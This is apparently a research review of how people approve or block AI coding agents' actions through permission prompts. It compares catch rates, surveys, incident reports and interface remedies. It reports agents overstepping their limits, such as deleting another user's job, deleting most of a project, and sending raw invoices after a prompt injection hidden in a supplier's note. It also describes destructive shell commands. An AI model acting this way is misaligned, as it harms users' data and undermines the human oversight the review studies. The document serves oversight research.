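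Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python a series of short programming tasks, which an agent carried out for them. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an ordinary mistake that the supplied tests didn't reveal. In another third, the mistake made those tests fail. Participants found and fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

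The table sets the five results side by side.

| Test | What people judged | How common the danger was | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding With "Enemy"* | Code from a task of about five hours | One hidden task within the work | 6% |
| Anthropic | Permission prompts in a coding session | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Short pieces of code | A hidden mistake in one task out of three | 39% |
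| Yan | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Shell commands, with 60 seconds in all | About 34% of commands | 66% |

Catch rates were lowest in the two tests where danger appeared only once. In the other three, between a third and two-fifths of the items were dangerous, and catch rates ranged from 39% to 66% but did not rise or fall with that share. These five tests can't prove that people miss dangers because they are rare, since the tests differ in many other ways and none varied only the share of dangerous items. There are still good reasons to expect such an effect.

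### Knowing that something is wrong

People who play the game know that it contains threats because their task is to find them, while Anthropic's testers had no reason to expect one. The players therefore know what to look for and have a reason to look.

The strongest sign that it matters whether people are looking for danger comes from comparing how two groups handled similarly dangerous commands. Players of the game blocked 88.3% of the obviously destructive commands, even with only a few seconds for each. Anthropic's testers, who had no such time limit, blocked 13.6% of commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Unless the testers knew far less than the players, or the two organisations mean very different things by "obvious" and "clear", most testers who approved these commands could probably have recognised the danger if someone had asked them to look for it. If so, a quiz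 on dangerous commands would be a poor predictor of how the same people behave at work.

Dissanayake and colleagues offer some more direct evidence. Halfway through their study, they showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden mistakes (27.8%) before this feedback and 18 of 35 (51.4%) after it. Practice may account for part of the improvement, since everyone had already completed the first half by then.

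The effect of an alarming experience may not last. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the difference was larger than expected from chance.

Knowing that agents can be dangerous doesn't seem to have the same effect as expecting a danger now. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve actions more quickly, so knowing about incidents doesn't necessarily make people careless.

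### A third of the commands, or almost none

How a reviewer should respond to a vague suspicion depends on the base rate, which is the share of commands that are dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unfamiliar web address appears in 60% of dangerous commands and 10% of harmless ones. A command containing such an address is much more likely to be dangerous if dangerous commands are common than if they are rare.

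| | Game: 340 of 1,000 commands are dangerous | Work: 5 of 1,000 commands are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands with the feature | 204 | 3 |
| Harmless commands with the feature | 66 | About 100 |
| Share of suspicious commands that are dangerous | About 76% | About 3% |

Blocking every command with the suspicious feature would be right three times out of four in the game but wrong about 97 times in 100 at work, where a developer would soon stop doing it. A high catch rate in the game may therefore reflect a greater readiness to block rather than a better understanding of commands. The 45% block rate for `rm -rf dist/` also suggests this, since nobody could get through a day's work while refusing nearly half of such requests.

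This also limits what the game can predict. A player who catches two threats in three when a third of the commands are threats may catch a far smaller share when only one in a thousand is. The tests don't show how much the rate would fall.

### Time and the kind of danger

Players of the game did better than Anthropic's testers despite having less time, so time pressure can't explain the difference. Yan's participants also worked quickly, averaging 142 seconds for 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, and still blocked more than half of the unrequested actions. A reviewer who is looking for a problem can catch it in a few seconds when the effect is easy to see.

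Time matters more when the danger is hidden. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the fix itself, so the figures don't prove that five more minutes would have helped participants fix the mistakes they missed. But six seconds is too short to open a project file and trace what `npm run analyze` would do, and the game didn't allow for it.

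An overall catch rate is an average over the particular dangers tested, and the choice of dangers can change it as much as the choice of people. In the game, a test of only obviously destructive commands would have given a catch rate of 88%, and a test of only `npm run analyze` would have given 35%. Dissanayake and colleagues found an even wider range, from 8% for the hardest hidden mistake to 75% for the easiest. In Yan's study, participants blocked 12% of the phone calls to the airport but 79% of the attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling.

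This explanation can't account for Anthropic's low figure if its commands were as clearly dangerous as it says. The same testers would presumably have caught an even smaller share of indirect commands or quiet disclosures.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. An AI model then graded each session on the severity and explicit-request scales described earlier.

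Of flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action (severity 7 or more out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence has an advantage over all the experiments because the projects were real and the developers had something to lose. But it doesn't establish that manual approval caused the extra harm, because auto mode was optional at the time. Developers may have kept manual approval because they worked on live systems, where any mistake is more serious, and that could explain the difference.

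The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each kind of session its systems flagged.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. This could happen if, for example, longer sessions gave the safety systems more to flag. The true numbers might equally favour auto mode more than the published comparison does. Agents also tend to work for longer in auto mode, so each session has more opportunities for harm, and a comparison per action might favour auto mode further.

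Manual approval also doesn't mean that a person saw every command, since about half of terminal users had standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person had approved the harmful actions in these sessions. If many of them ran under standing rules, the 6.3% reflects permissions that were too broad as well as prompts that people misjudged. The grading adds some uncertainty too, since the announcement doesn't include figures on how often the AI model's grades agreed with people's.

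Only an experiment that randomly assigned similar developers to the two modes could separate these explanations. The mode that let more harm through in the controlled study also did so in production. The production figures don't include a catch rate, because nobody counted the dangerous commands that people blocked.

Reports of accidents have the same limitation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In most of these (80), the user had set the agent to act without asking, so nobody reviewed its actions beforehand. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, a prompt showed the command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. The reports do not show how many similar commands other people stopped in time, because someone who blocks a deletion has no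 accident to report.

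## Why do people approve commands they should have stopped?

A reviewer may approve a dangerous command because they don't know what it does, because they don't read it carefully, or because the approval prompt leaves out the fact that makes it dangerous. These causes need different fixes, since training won't help a reviewer who isn't reading the command, and even a careful reader can't spot a danger if the prompt omits the relevant fact.

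One case from Anthropic's internal incident log could involve any of these causes. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of machines. The agent listed the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Suppose the approval prompt had shown this line:

```
kubectl delete job train-eval-2
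```

A reviewer who has never used `kubectl`, the program that controls Kubernetes, might not realise that the command stops the job as well as removing it from a list. An expert in a hurry might click "allow" without reading the name. Even an expert who read every word couldn't tell from this line whose job it was, or that the agent had guessed.

Whatever the reason for an approval, the record shows only a click on "allow". To find the reason, researchers have to question the reviewer or run experiments that change one condition at a time.

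| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | The reviewer can't say what the command does even when someone asks them to study it |
| Lack of attention | The reviewer recognises the danger in a quiz but approves the same command at work |
| Missing information | Skilled and attentive reviewers approve the command, but block it once the prompt includes the missing fact |

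*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a design that can isolate the effect of missing information. Eighty volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four interfaces. The first was a conventional prompt that left out the details of the action, and the second included them. The third added the rules in force and a chronological log of the agent's earlier actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the earlier actions to the new request and showed their combined consequence. If people judge better with the fourth interface than with the third, their difficulty was in connecting the facts, because both interfaces supplied them. With only 20 people per interface, the comparison can reliably detect only large differences.

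One cause can also lead to another. People who can't understand shell commands gain little by reading them, so they may stop trying. Even a skilled reviewer learns that reading a prompt is a waste of time if it never contains the important fact. Quick clicking is a sign of inattention, but the inattention may have begun because the reviewer lacked knowledge or the prompt lacked information.

### Approving 97 prompts out of 100

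Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic thought this suggested that many users were clicking by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

That acknowledgement weakens the argument a good deal. As the earlier invented example of 1,000 commands showed, even a good reviewer approves nearly everything when few commands are dangerous. The real share of dangerous commands is probably much lower than 3%. To test its automated check, Anthropic put together a set of only 52 real examples of Claude overstepping its instructions. In each, Claude attempted something dangerous in a real session, and someone noticed and recorded it. We can't calculate a rate from the 52, because Anthropic doesn't say how many actions it drew them from, and any that nobody noticed are missing.

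Anthropic says that auto mode's automated check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company. If a typical session has dozens of actions, the check probably blocked well under 1% of them, and some of those blocks must have been false alarms.

As the approval rate rose from 93% to 97% over five months, the refusal rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but the agents may also have improved, or the more cautious users may have moved to other settings. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the trend doesn't show why refusals fell.

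Refusals are an imperfect sign of caution too, because people also click "deny" when an agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had stepped in for one of those reasons, compared with 34% who said they had done so because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. If refusals at prompts follow the same pattern, many of the 3% were unrelated to danger.

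Claude Code users are much more likely to reject a plan, which describes what the agent intends to do before it starts, than a command. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of plans. Users therefore don't approve everything put in front of them, but inattention may not explain the difference. A plan is in ordinary language, so judging it takes less technical knowledge, and it sets out the whole approach, whereas a command prompt shows one step. Users may also reject a plan because they have thought of a better one, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

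### Turning the prompts off

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed everything run through a language such as Python or Node, which permits nearly as much. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Either way, about half or more of the people who wrote rules had in effect allowed almost any command.

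A quarter of interactive sessions start with the approval prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

People who use these settings have decided in advance not to review commands. This can be reasonable in a disposable container with no passwords or valuable files, but it is reckless on a machine with access to a customer database. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two situations. Anthropic does cite fatigue as a motive in its account of Gusto, which adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

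Users also rely on automatic approval more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic usage data showing that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have shifted their attention from the prompts to the work itself. In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary.

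Watching an agent work can replace approving its commands only when there is time to stop a mistake. A developer who sees an agent taking a wrong approach has several minutes to interrupt it, but `rm -rf` can empty a folder before anyone has finished reading the command.

### Approval problems in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides the best evidence on how often missing information contributes to accidents. Researchers from two American universities and Microsoft collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

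The researchers classed 158 of the reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of a possible attack, and 83 as flaws with no demonstrated harm.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 reports and defined a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, checked its output by hand, and adjusted the definitions as they went. A report could have several causes. The AI model made a mistake in 168 reports, the software around the model failed to prevent harm in 218, and user review was a contributing cause in 105.

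Of those 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt that told the user too little, so six involved both. The paper attributes automatic approval to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Sometimes the user only wanted to get one job done. A user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its deletion protection so it could remove duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project.

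An approval prompt can obscure even a small effect. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file one folder above the project. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word with the text-editing program `sed`, and then searched the file for the old and new words. The prompt did not state that the script would change only one word. The user could also choose not to be asked about `sed -i` again, although `sed -i` can rewrite any file that the account is allowed to change. Someone fluent in shell commands could have worked all this out, so the prompt was difficult partly because understanding it required that knowledge.

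Knowing the shell doesn't help a reviewer spot the danger in `cargo build`, which builds a Rust program. If the program depends on a malicious package, the build can read the user's login key and alter the shell's startup file. The approval prompt shows only the command, not the package's code.

The counts of 80 and 31 don't show that inattention causes more accidents than missing information. Neither label covers users who saw a clear prompt, could understand it and approved it anyway, as many of Anthropic's testers apparently did. People who file a complaint about a product may also be more willing to mention a confusing prompt than their own careless click. And some of the 31 reports may describe a misleading prompt that a researcher found before it misled anyone.

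The reports suggest why people may not learn from their mistakes. In 68% of the cases where a report showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, but the true share must be lower, because people seldom report harm they haven't noticed. A reviewer who approves a command that quietly leaks a password will usually see the task succeed, so has no reason to read the next prompt more carefully.

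### What practitioners look at

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who work in software how they deal with permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey that 115 others completed. They screened out respondents who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and 107 answered the questions about permissions. The table shows how these respondents said they handled requests. The shares total more than 100% because people could give several answers.

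| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or the title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Answers of this kind depend heavily on the wording. Elsewhere in the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Both figures are self-reported and were not checked against observed behaviour.

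In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they took more care when an agent requested permission to write or delete files or gain extra rights, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. More than two-thirds said they were less likely to allow an action that didn't fit the task. Some said they would never allow certain requests, with 61.7% ruling out access to sensitive data, 56.1% ruling out administrator rights, and 23.4% ruling out deletion.

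These rules of thumb do catch some dangers. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C: drive even though it was working in a confined environment. This interviewee routinely asks agents why a deletion is needed and prefers to perform justified deletions by hand.

The same habits still let some harmful commands through. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to approve a request that only reads data, but a command that displays a file of passwords also only reads data. The reviewer has to notice that the file is sensitive to refuse it. Extra care with unexpected requests does not help against a harmful `npm run analyze`, because the command looks like something an agent would normally run. Players of the game by scalex.dev missed this threat more often than any other.

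The interviews also show that people stop reading for different reasons. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver some work, so they read nothing and tested the result later. Others relaxed because the agent was confined to a sandbox, which may be sensible. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, since people were reporting on themselves.

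People may also overestimate how well they understand agents. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how agents behaved, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood it only partly or not at all. This may be partly because the two groups were different people, but people may also notice doubts in a half-hour interview that they wouldn't notice when filling in a multiple-choice form. Several interviewees said they understood only what they could see, such as the agent's output and the changes it made. Both groups were recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented.

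### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The survey by Wu and colleagues provides little evidence that people who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. The difference between careful code reviewers and the others was small (61% against 67%), but the survey can't rule out a larger one. Within the margin of error, the careful group's odds could be anywhere from less than half those of the others to about 40% higher.

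Both percentages also make developers seem more lax than their answers show, because they include anyone who was lax about at least one of seven types of action. The share for any single type was lower, from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services.

Inspecting diffs was one habit that did make a difference. Developers who did it were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands unread, and were more careful about secret files, personal or confidential data, and changes to production systems. The effect was moderate. If a developer who inspected diffs were paired at random with one who didn't, the one who didn't would be the laxer of the two more often than the reverse, by 25 to 33 percentage points.

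Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Alternatively, people who read diffs may be more careful or more skilled in general. General care alone isn't a convincing explanation, because people who described themselves as careful code reviewers showed no clear advantage, though "I inspect diffs" may be a more reliable answer than "I review carefully". The researchers tested 76 combinations of habit and action type and found six reliable links, but in one of them, developers who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read secret files without close review.

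Of the developers who were aware of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey.

The cause may well run the other way. The question covered worrying practices as well as incidents, such as an agent writing passwords into code, and developers who let agents do a lot unchecked will come across more of these. The adjustment accounted for the amount of use but not for how freely people let their agents work. Developers who gave agents more independence also approved actions without close review more often in 48 of the 77 combinations the researchers examined, so the people who delegate the most may pay the least attention to prompts.

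Worry alone doesn't seem to protect people from approving unsafe commands. Most respondents (62%) were very or extremely concerned about such commands. Those who were more concerned tended to have some better privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before giving an agent a task, but they did not make greater use of safeguards. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than the others to approve six of the seven types of action without close review.

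People may approve these commands partly because understanding them takes effort. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was stronger among those who found approval requests and other interruptions mentally demanding. These developers may be able to understand the code, but not in the time they are willing to spend. If so, asking whether they lacked knowledge or attention makes little sense.

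All of these results depend on what people remembered about the previous month. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey service, and kept 203 of 583 submissions. Most of the rejected submissions came from people who finished in under 13 minutes. Rejecting them was a reasonable way to exclude bots and careless answers, but it may also have excluded some real developers who rush through forms and may rush through approval prompts too. The survey also didn't ask about standing rules. A developer who allows safe commands in advance and reads the rest sees a very different set of prompts from one who is asked to approve every command.

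### Does knowing the shell help?

There is little direct evidence on whether knowledge of the shell affects which commands people approve. Anthropic and scalex.dev ran the two tests that used command prompts, but neither published separate results for people with more and less knowledge of the shell. The surveys didn't test respondents' skill, and Salerno and colleagues collected too little background information in theirs to compare junior and senior staff.

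An experiment by Yan provides some indirect evidence that difficult wording isn't the only reason people approve too much. The prompts were in plain language, so people didn't need technical knowledge to understand them. Even so, people who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the actions nobody had asked for. Prompt fatigue doesn't explain this either, because there were only 18 prompts.

Some of these approvals probably reflected what people wanted. Before the task, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle certain actions, and the outcomes matched those preferences about three-quarters of the time. Someone who doesn't mind an assistant reading their bank transactions isn't making a mistake by their own standards when they allow it. Preferences vary less for shell commands, since hardly anyone wants to lose a home folder, but people may reasonably disagree about whether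 an agent should restart a server or install a package.

Yan's experiment also tested, on a small scale, whether people do better with fewer prompts. For a second group of 44, an AI model automatically approved eight routine actions, leaving participants with ten prompts, seven of them for unrequested actions. They approved 46.1% of those seven, slightly more than the people who saw all 18 prompts, though the difference could easily be chance. Removing the routine prompts raised the share of unrequested actions from 39% to 70% but evidently didn't make people much stricter. They may have assumed that the model had already checked whatever reached them. The test provides little evidence about fatigue, since even the longer version took less than two and a half minutes on average.

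How much skill helps must depend on the command. A reviewer needs specific knowledge, not just attention, to recognise that `find . -delete -name "*.tmp"` deletes everything in the folder. With `cargo build`, skill helps only if the reviewer also reads other files. For a plainly dangerous command, reading it may be enough.

Expertise may even make reviewers less attentive. Experts recognise common commands at a glance, and practitioners say they read familiar requests least. An expert who has run `git clean -fd` many times knows what it deletes, but may approve it without checking which folder the agent is in.

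## What helps a reviewer judge better?

Remedies can give reviewers knowledge or facts they lack, leave them fewer decisions to make, or make a wrong decision easier to undo. Researchers tested such remedies on people in five studies. Two studies counted right and wrong decisions, but neither used shell commands. The other three mostly recorded what people thought of a tool or how they used it, which is weaker evidence because a person can feel well informed and still approve the wrong action.

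### Explaining the command

In *RACONTEUR*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to explain shell commands to security analysts. The model explains each part of a flagged command, summarises what the whole command does, and names the type of attack it resembles. If a command is private to a company, the system looks up its documentation first.

In one example, a malicious command connects a shell to a remote computer, letting whoever controls that computer run commands on the victim's machine. It looks much like a harmless command that checks whether a web server is running, because both open a network connection and redirect input and output through a numbered channel. A reviewer who can't read shell syntax could hardly tell the two apart, but a sentence in plain English saying what the command does would be enough.

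Deng and colleagues asked 52 computer science students, 35% of whom had at most three years of shell experience, to rate each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it helped them understand the command and tell whether it was malicious. The students rated RACONTEUR above three general-purpose models for malicious commands, but GPT-4 did slightly better than RACONTEUR on detail and correctness for harmless ones. They liked explanations with a clear structure and explicit warnings.

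Deng and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rather than the students to judge whether commands were malicious. It detected 79.2% of the malicious commands when given RACONTEUR's explanations and 59.8% when given GPT-4's. The explanations evidently contained useful information, but a person might make better or worse use of it. Today's models probably explain commands better than any of those tested.

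*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites experiments showing that explanations can make people rely too heavily on an AI system unless the explanations also make its answers easier to check. It also cites 2026 work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose display helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also gave them false confidence. Plain language alone isn't enough, since Yan's participants had it and still approved many actions nobody had asked for.

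An explanation based only on a command's text also can't supply facts that aren't in it. For `rm -rf "$OUT"/*`, a model could correctly write that the command deletes the contents of the folder named in `OUT`. That would reassure a reviewer who didn't know that the variable was empty and that the command would therefore run on `/*`.

### Running it somewhere safe first

A preview can reveal an empty variable because it runs the command and shows the result. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Bash scripts. Each time the user saves a script, the tool runs it in a simulated file system, where the script can read the real files but its changes go into a separate folder. Beside each line, the tool shows the output, any variables that changed, and any files added, altered or removed. In a loop, a slider lets the user look at each repetition.

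The main example is a script that sorts photographs into folders by year. The line `mv $f $year` moves a photograph into the folder `2022` if that folder exists. If it doesn't, the line renames the photograph to `2022`, and the next photograph from that year overwrites it. The preview shows this before any real photographs are lost.

Seven people with between one and 20 years of shell experience tried ShellVis on four tasks. One task was close to reviewing an agent's work. The researchers presented this script as the product of a code assistant, meant to delete the folders of users who had closed their accounts, and asked whether it was correct:

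```
cat users-to-delete.txt | while read LINE; do
  rm -rf "users/$LINE"
done
```

The list of names contained a blank line. When the loop reaches it, `LINE` is empty and the command deletes the entire `users` folder. Participants found the problem, but all of them had ShellVis, so we can't tell how many would have found it without help. The question also gave them a reason to look for a mistake, which an approval prompt normally doesn't do.

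All seven participants gave ShellVis's line-by-line feedback and simulated file system the highest possible rating. Three said they normally put `echo` in front of a destructive command so that the shell prints the command instead of running it, and ShellVis saves them that work. Several participants pointed out that they could miss a problem in a repetition that the slider wasn't showing, for example if the blank line were the 212th of 300.

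One participant expected to use AI assistants more with ShellVis, because their mistakes would do less harm. That would be true only for mistakes whose effects stay inside the simulation. ShellVis doesn't intercept network traffic, so previewing a script that uploads a password file would leak the passwords. The prototype, built for macOS, also lets any command that uses a full path reach the real files. If `OUT` is empty, `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` expands to full paths, so the preview itself could delete the user's documents. Because of this flaw, Horowitz and Heer consider the prototype unfit for general use, but they expect that a Linux version could solve the problem.

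No tool can simulate how another company's server will respond to a request. For such cases Horowitz and Heer suggest pausing the script and asking the user whether to go ahead, which amounts to another approval prompt.

### Stating the consequence

Even a perfect preview doesn't show whether the user wanted the effect. The four-interface experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* addressed this by showing each request beside the user's original instructions.

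In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent's request to send this file to the auditor looks fine because the user approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary. The fourth interface displayed "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" above the buttons, with a link to the steps that proved it, but didn't indicate whether this broke the rules.

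The table gives the results. Each row covers 20 people, who together judged 120 harmful and 120 legitimate requests.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False alarms | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
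| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving people more facts produced most of the improvement. The catch rate was 22.5 percentage points higher with the full log than with the short description, while false alarms rose by about four. This supports the view that missing information causes many wrong approvals, at least when the danger lies in earlier steps.

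Stating the consequence raised the catch rate by about another eight points, but with groups this small the true effect could be anywhere from a gain of about 20 points to a loss of about four. The increase in false alarms is just as uncertain. People decided about five seconds faster than with the log, a difference slightly larger than chance would easily explain.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy better when they saw the log or the stated consequence than when they saw only the short description. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is 0 for someone who is always certain and always right, and 0.25 for someone who gives every decision a 50% chance of being right. The score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the stated consequence.

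Stating the consequence did not measurably help reviewers when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People who saw both the log and the stated consequence approved 7 of 30 such requests. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, so the researchers suggest using a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

The participants were unpaid volunteers, half of the requests were malicious, and the tasks involved email, documents and purchasing. But the idea would carry over to many shell commands. In the earlier case where an agent guessed which job to cancel, the reviewer might have learned from a prompt that the agent had chosen `train-eval-2` because of a similar name and had not checked who owned it. Even an expert would not have found this information in the command.

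A person or tool must first produce a correct statement. The statements in the experiment were always correct, but when the researchers tested their automatic monitor separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked evidence for six. Reviewers who have learned to trust such statements might approve the missed violations more readily than if they had seen no statement. The researchers propose testing this with deliberately wrong summaries.

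Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the stated consequence. Few developers would accept the longer time for routine commands, so fuller prompts are practical only if people see fewer of them.

### Permission with a boundary

Standing rules lead to fewer prompts but often allow too much. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program designed to make these rules narrower. It checks each action before it reaches the agent's tools. It works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets agents use file systems, terminals, email and other services.

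Suppose an agent wants to search for price lists in `/project/sales/`. A conventional prompt lets the user allow the search tool once or always, and "always" covers every folder on the machine. ConLeash offers choices such as allowing searches only in that folder. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of `/home/` triggers a new one. ConLeash decides whether an action is inside a boundary by comparing where the data comes from, where it will go, how sensitive it is, and whether the action reads, changes or deletes anything.

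Sixteen people tested ConLeash against a conventional prompt. Beforehand, only three said that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said that they used "always allow" just to stop the prompts, though some may do so only sometimes. Each person completed three tasks with each interface. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond the request. For example, a user asked the agent to display a project's source code, and it also edited and deleted files and installed packages.

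With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% with the conventional prompt. Every lasting permission in ConLeash had a boundary, and 41.9% of actions then ran without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. They also reported more confidence that later actions would stay within what they intended.

These results show that people will use narrower permissions if a prompt offers them, but not that they judge actions better, because Li and colleagues don't report how often participants blocked the actions that went too far. ConLeash prompts the person when an agent crosses a boundary, but someone who clicks "allow" without reading will still let the action through. A person who always chose "allow once" on the conventional prompt would also have been prompted about those actions.

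The advantage should be larger in real work, where broad standing rules are common. Li and colleagues replayed 50 sessions recorded by six developers. Of 1,435 actions, 291 went outside what an earlier permission was meant to cover. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291, and conventional "always allow" rules flagged none. The test favoured the researchers' program because they counted crossings by ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. It still suggests a workload of about six such prompts per session, plus those needed to set the boundaries, instead of one for each of about 29 actions.

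Participants also seemed to misunderstand what conventional permissions allow. When the researchers described four ways "always allow" could lead to an unwanted action, most said they hadn't expected it, and they typically rated their concern at the top of the scale.

### Rules that leave the decision open

ConLeash also lets people write absolute prohibitions in ordinary language before the agent starts. The 16 participants wrote 48 of these, and the program enforced 45. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to enforce. In an experiment by Yan, people could choose between a firm rule and a postponed decision.

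Yan compared three groups of people with no professional background in software on the simulated day of email and travel described earlier. One group approved every action individually, and another answered only the requests that an AI model passed on. The third group, of 35 people, first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

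The group with rules blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that approved each action individually and 53.9% for the group with automated review. The gap between rules and individual approval was unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between rules and automated review was less certain, and was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

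The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", so the participant still had to decide later, and usually said yes. The table shows what happened to the 245 unrequested actions in this group.

| Rule the participant had set | Unrequested actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

When a prompt appeared, people who had written rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among those who reviewed everything. They approved each of the seven actions more often. For example, 17 of 23 let the assistant read private messages, versus 12 of 34 in the group without rules.

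Part of this difference comes from who got the prompts. The most cautious people chose "never", so they weren't asked and their refusals don't count in the 66.8%. This can't explain the whole result, because 60.4% of the unrequested actions went ahead even when the automatic blocks are included. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already taken care of safety, but the experiment didn't test this.

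People also didn't always stick to their earlier preferences. In 56 cases, a participant had said that an assistant should never take a particular action, but then set an "ask" rule that covered it. When prompted, they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

People had sensible reasons to choose "ask". In three of the four categories, the task needed some actions but not others, so a firm rule would sometimes have been wrong. The "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions. The task never required the assistant to read private information, so a "never" rule for that category wouldn't have blocked anything necessary. Even there, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", though they couldn't have known what the task would require.

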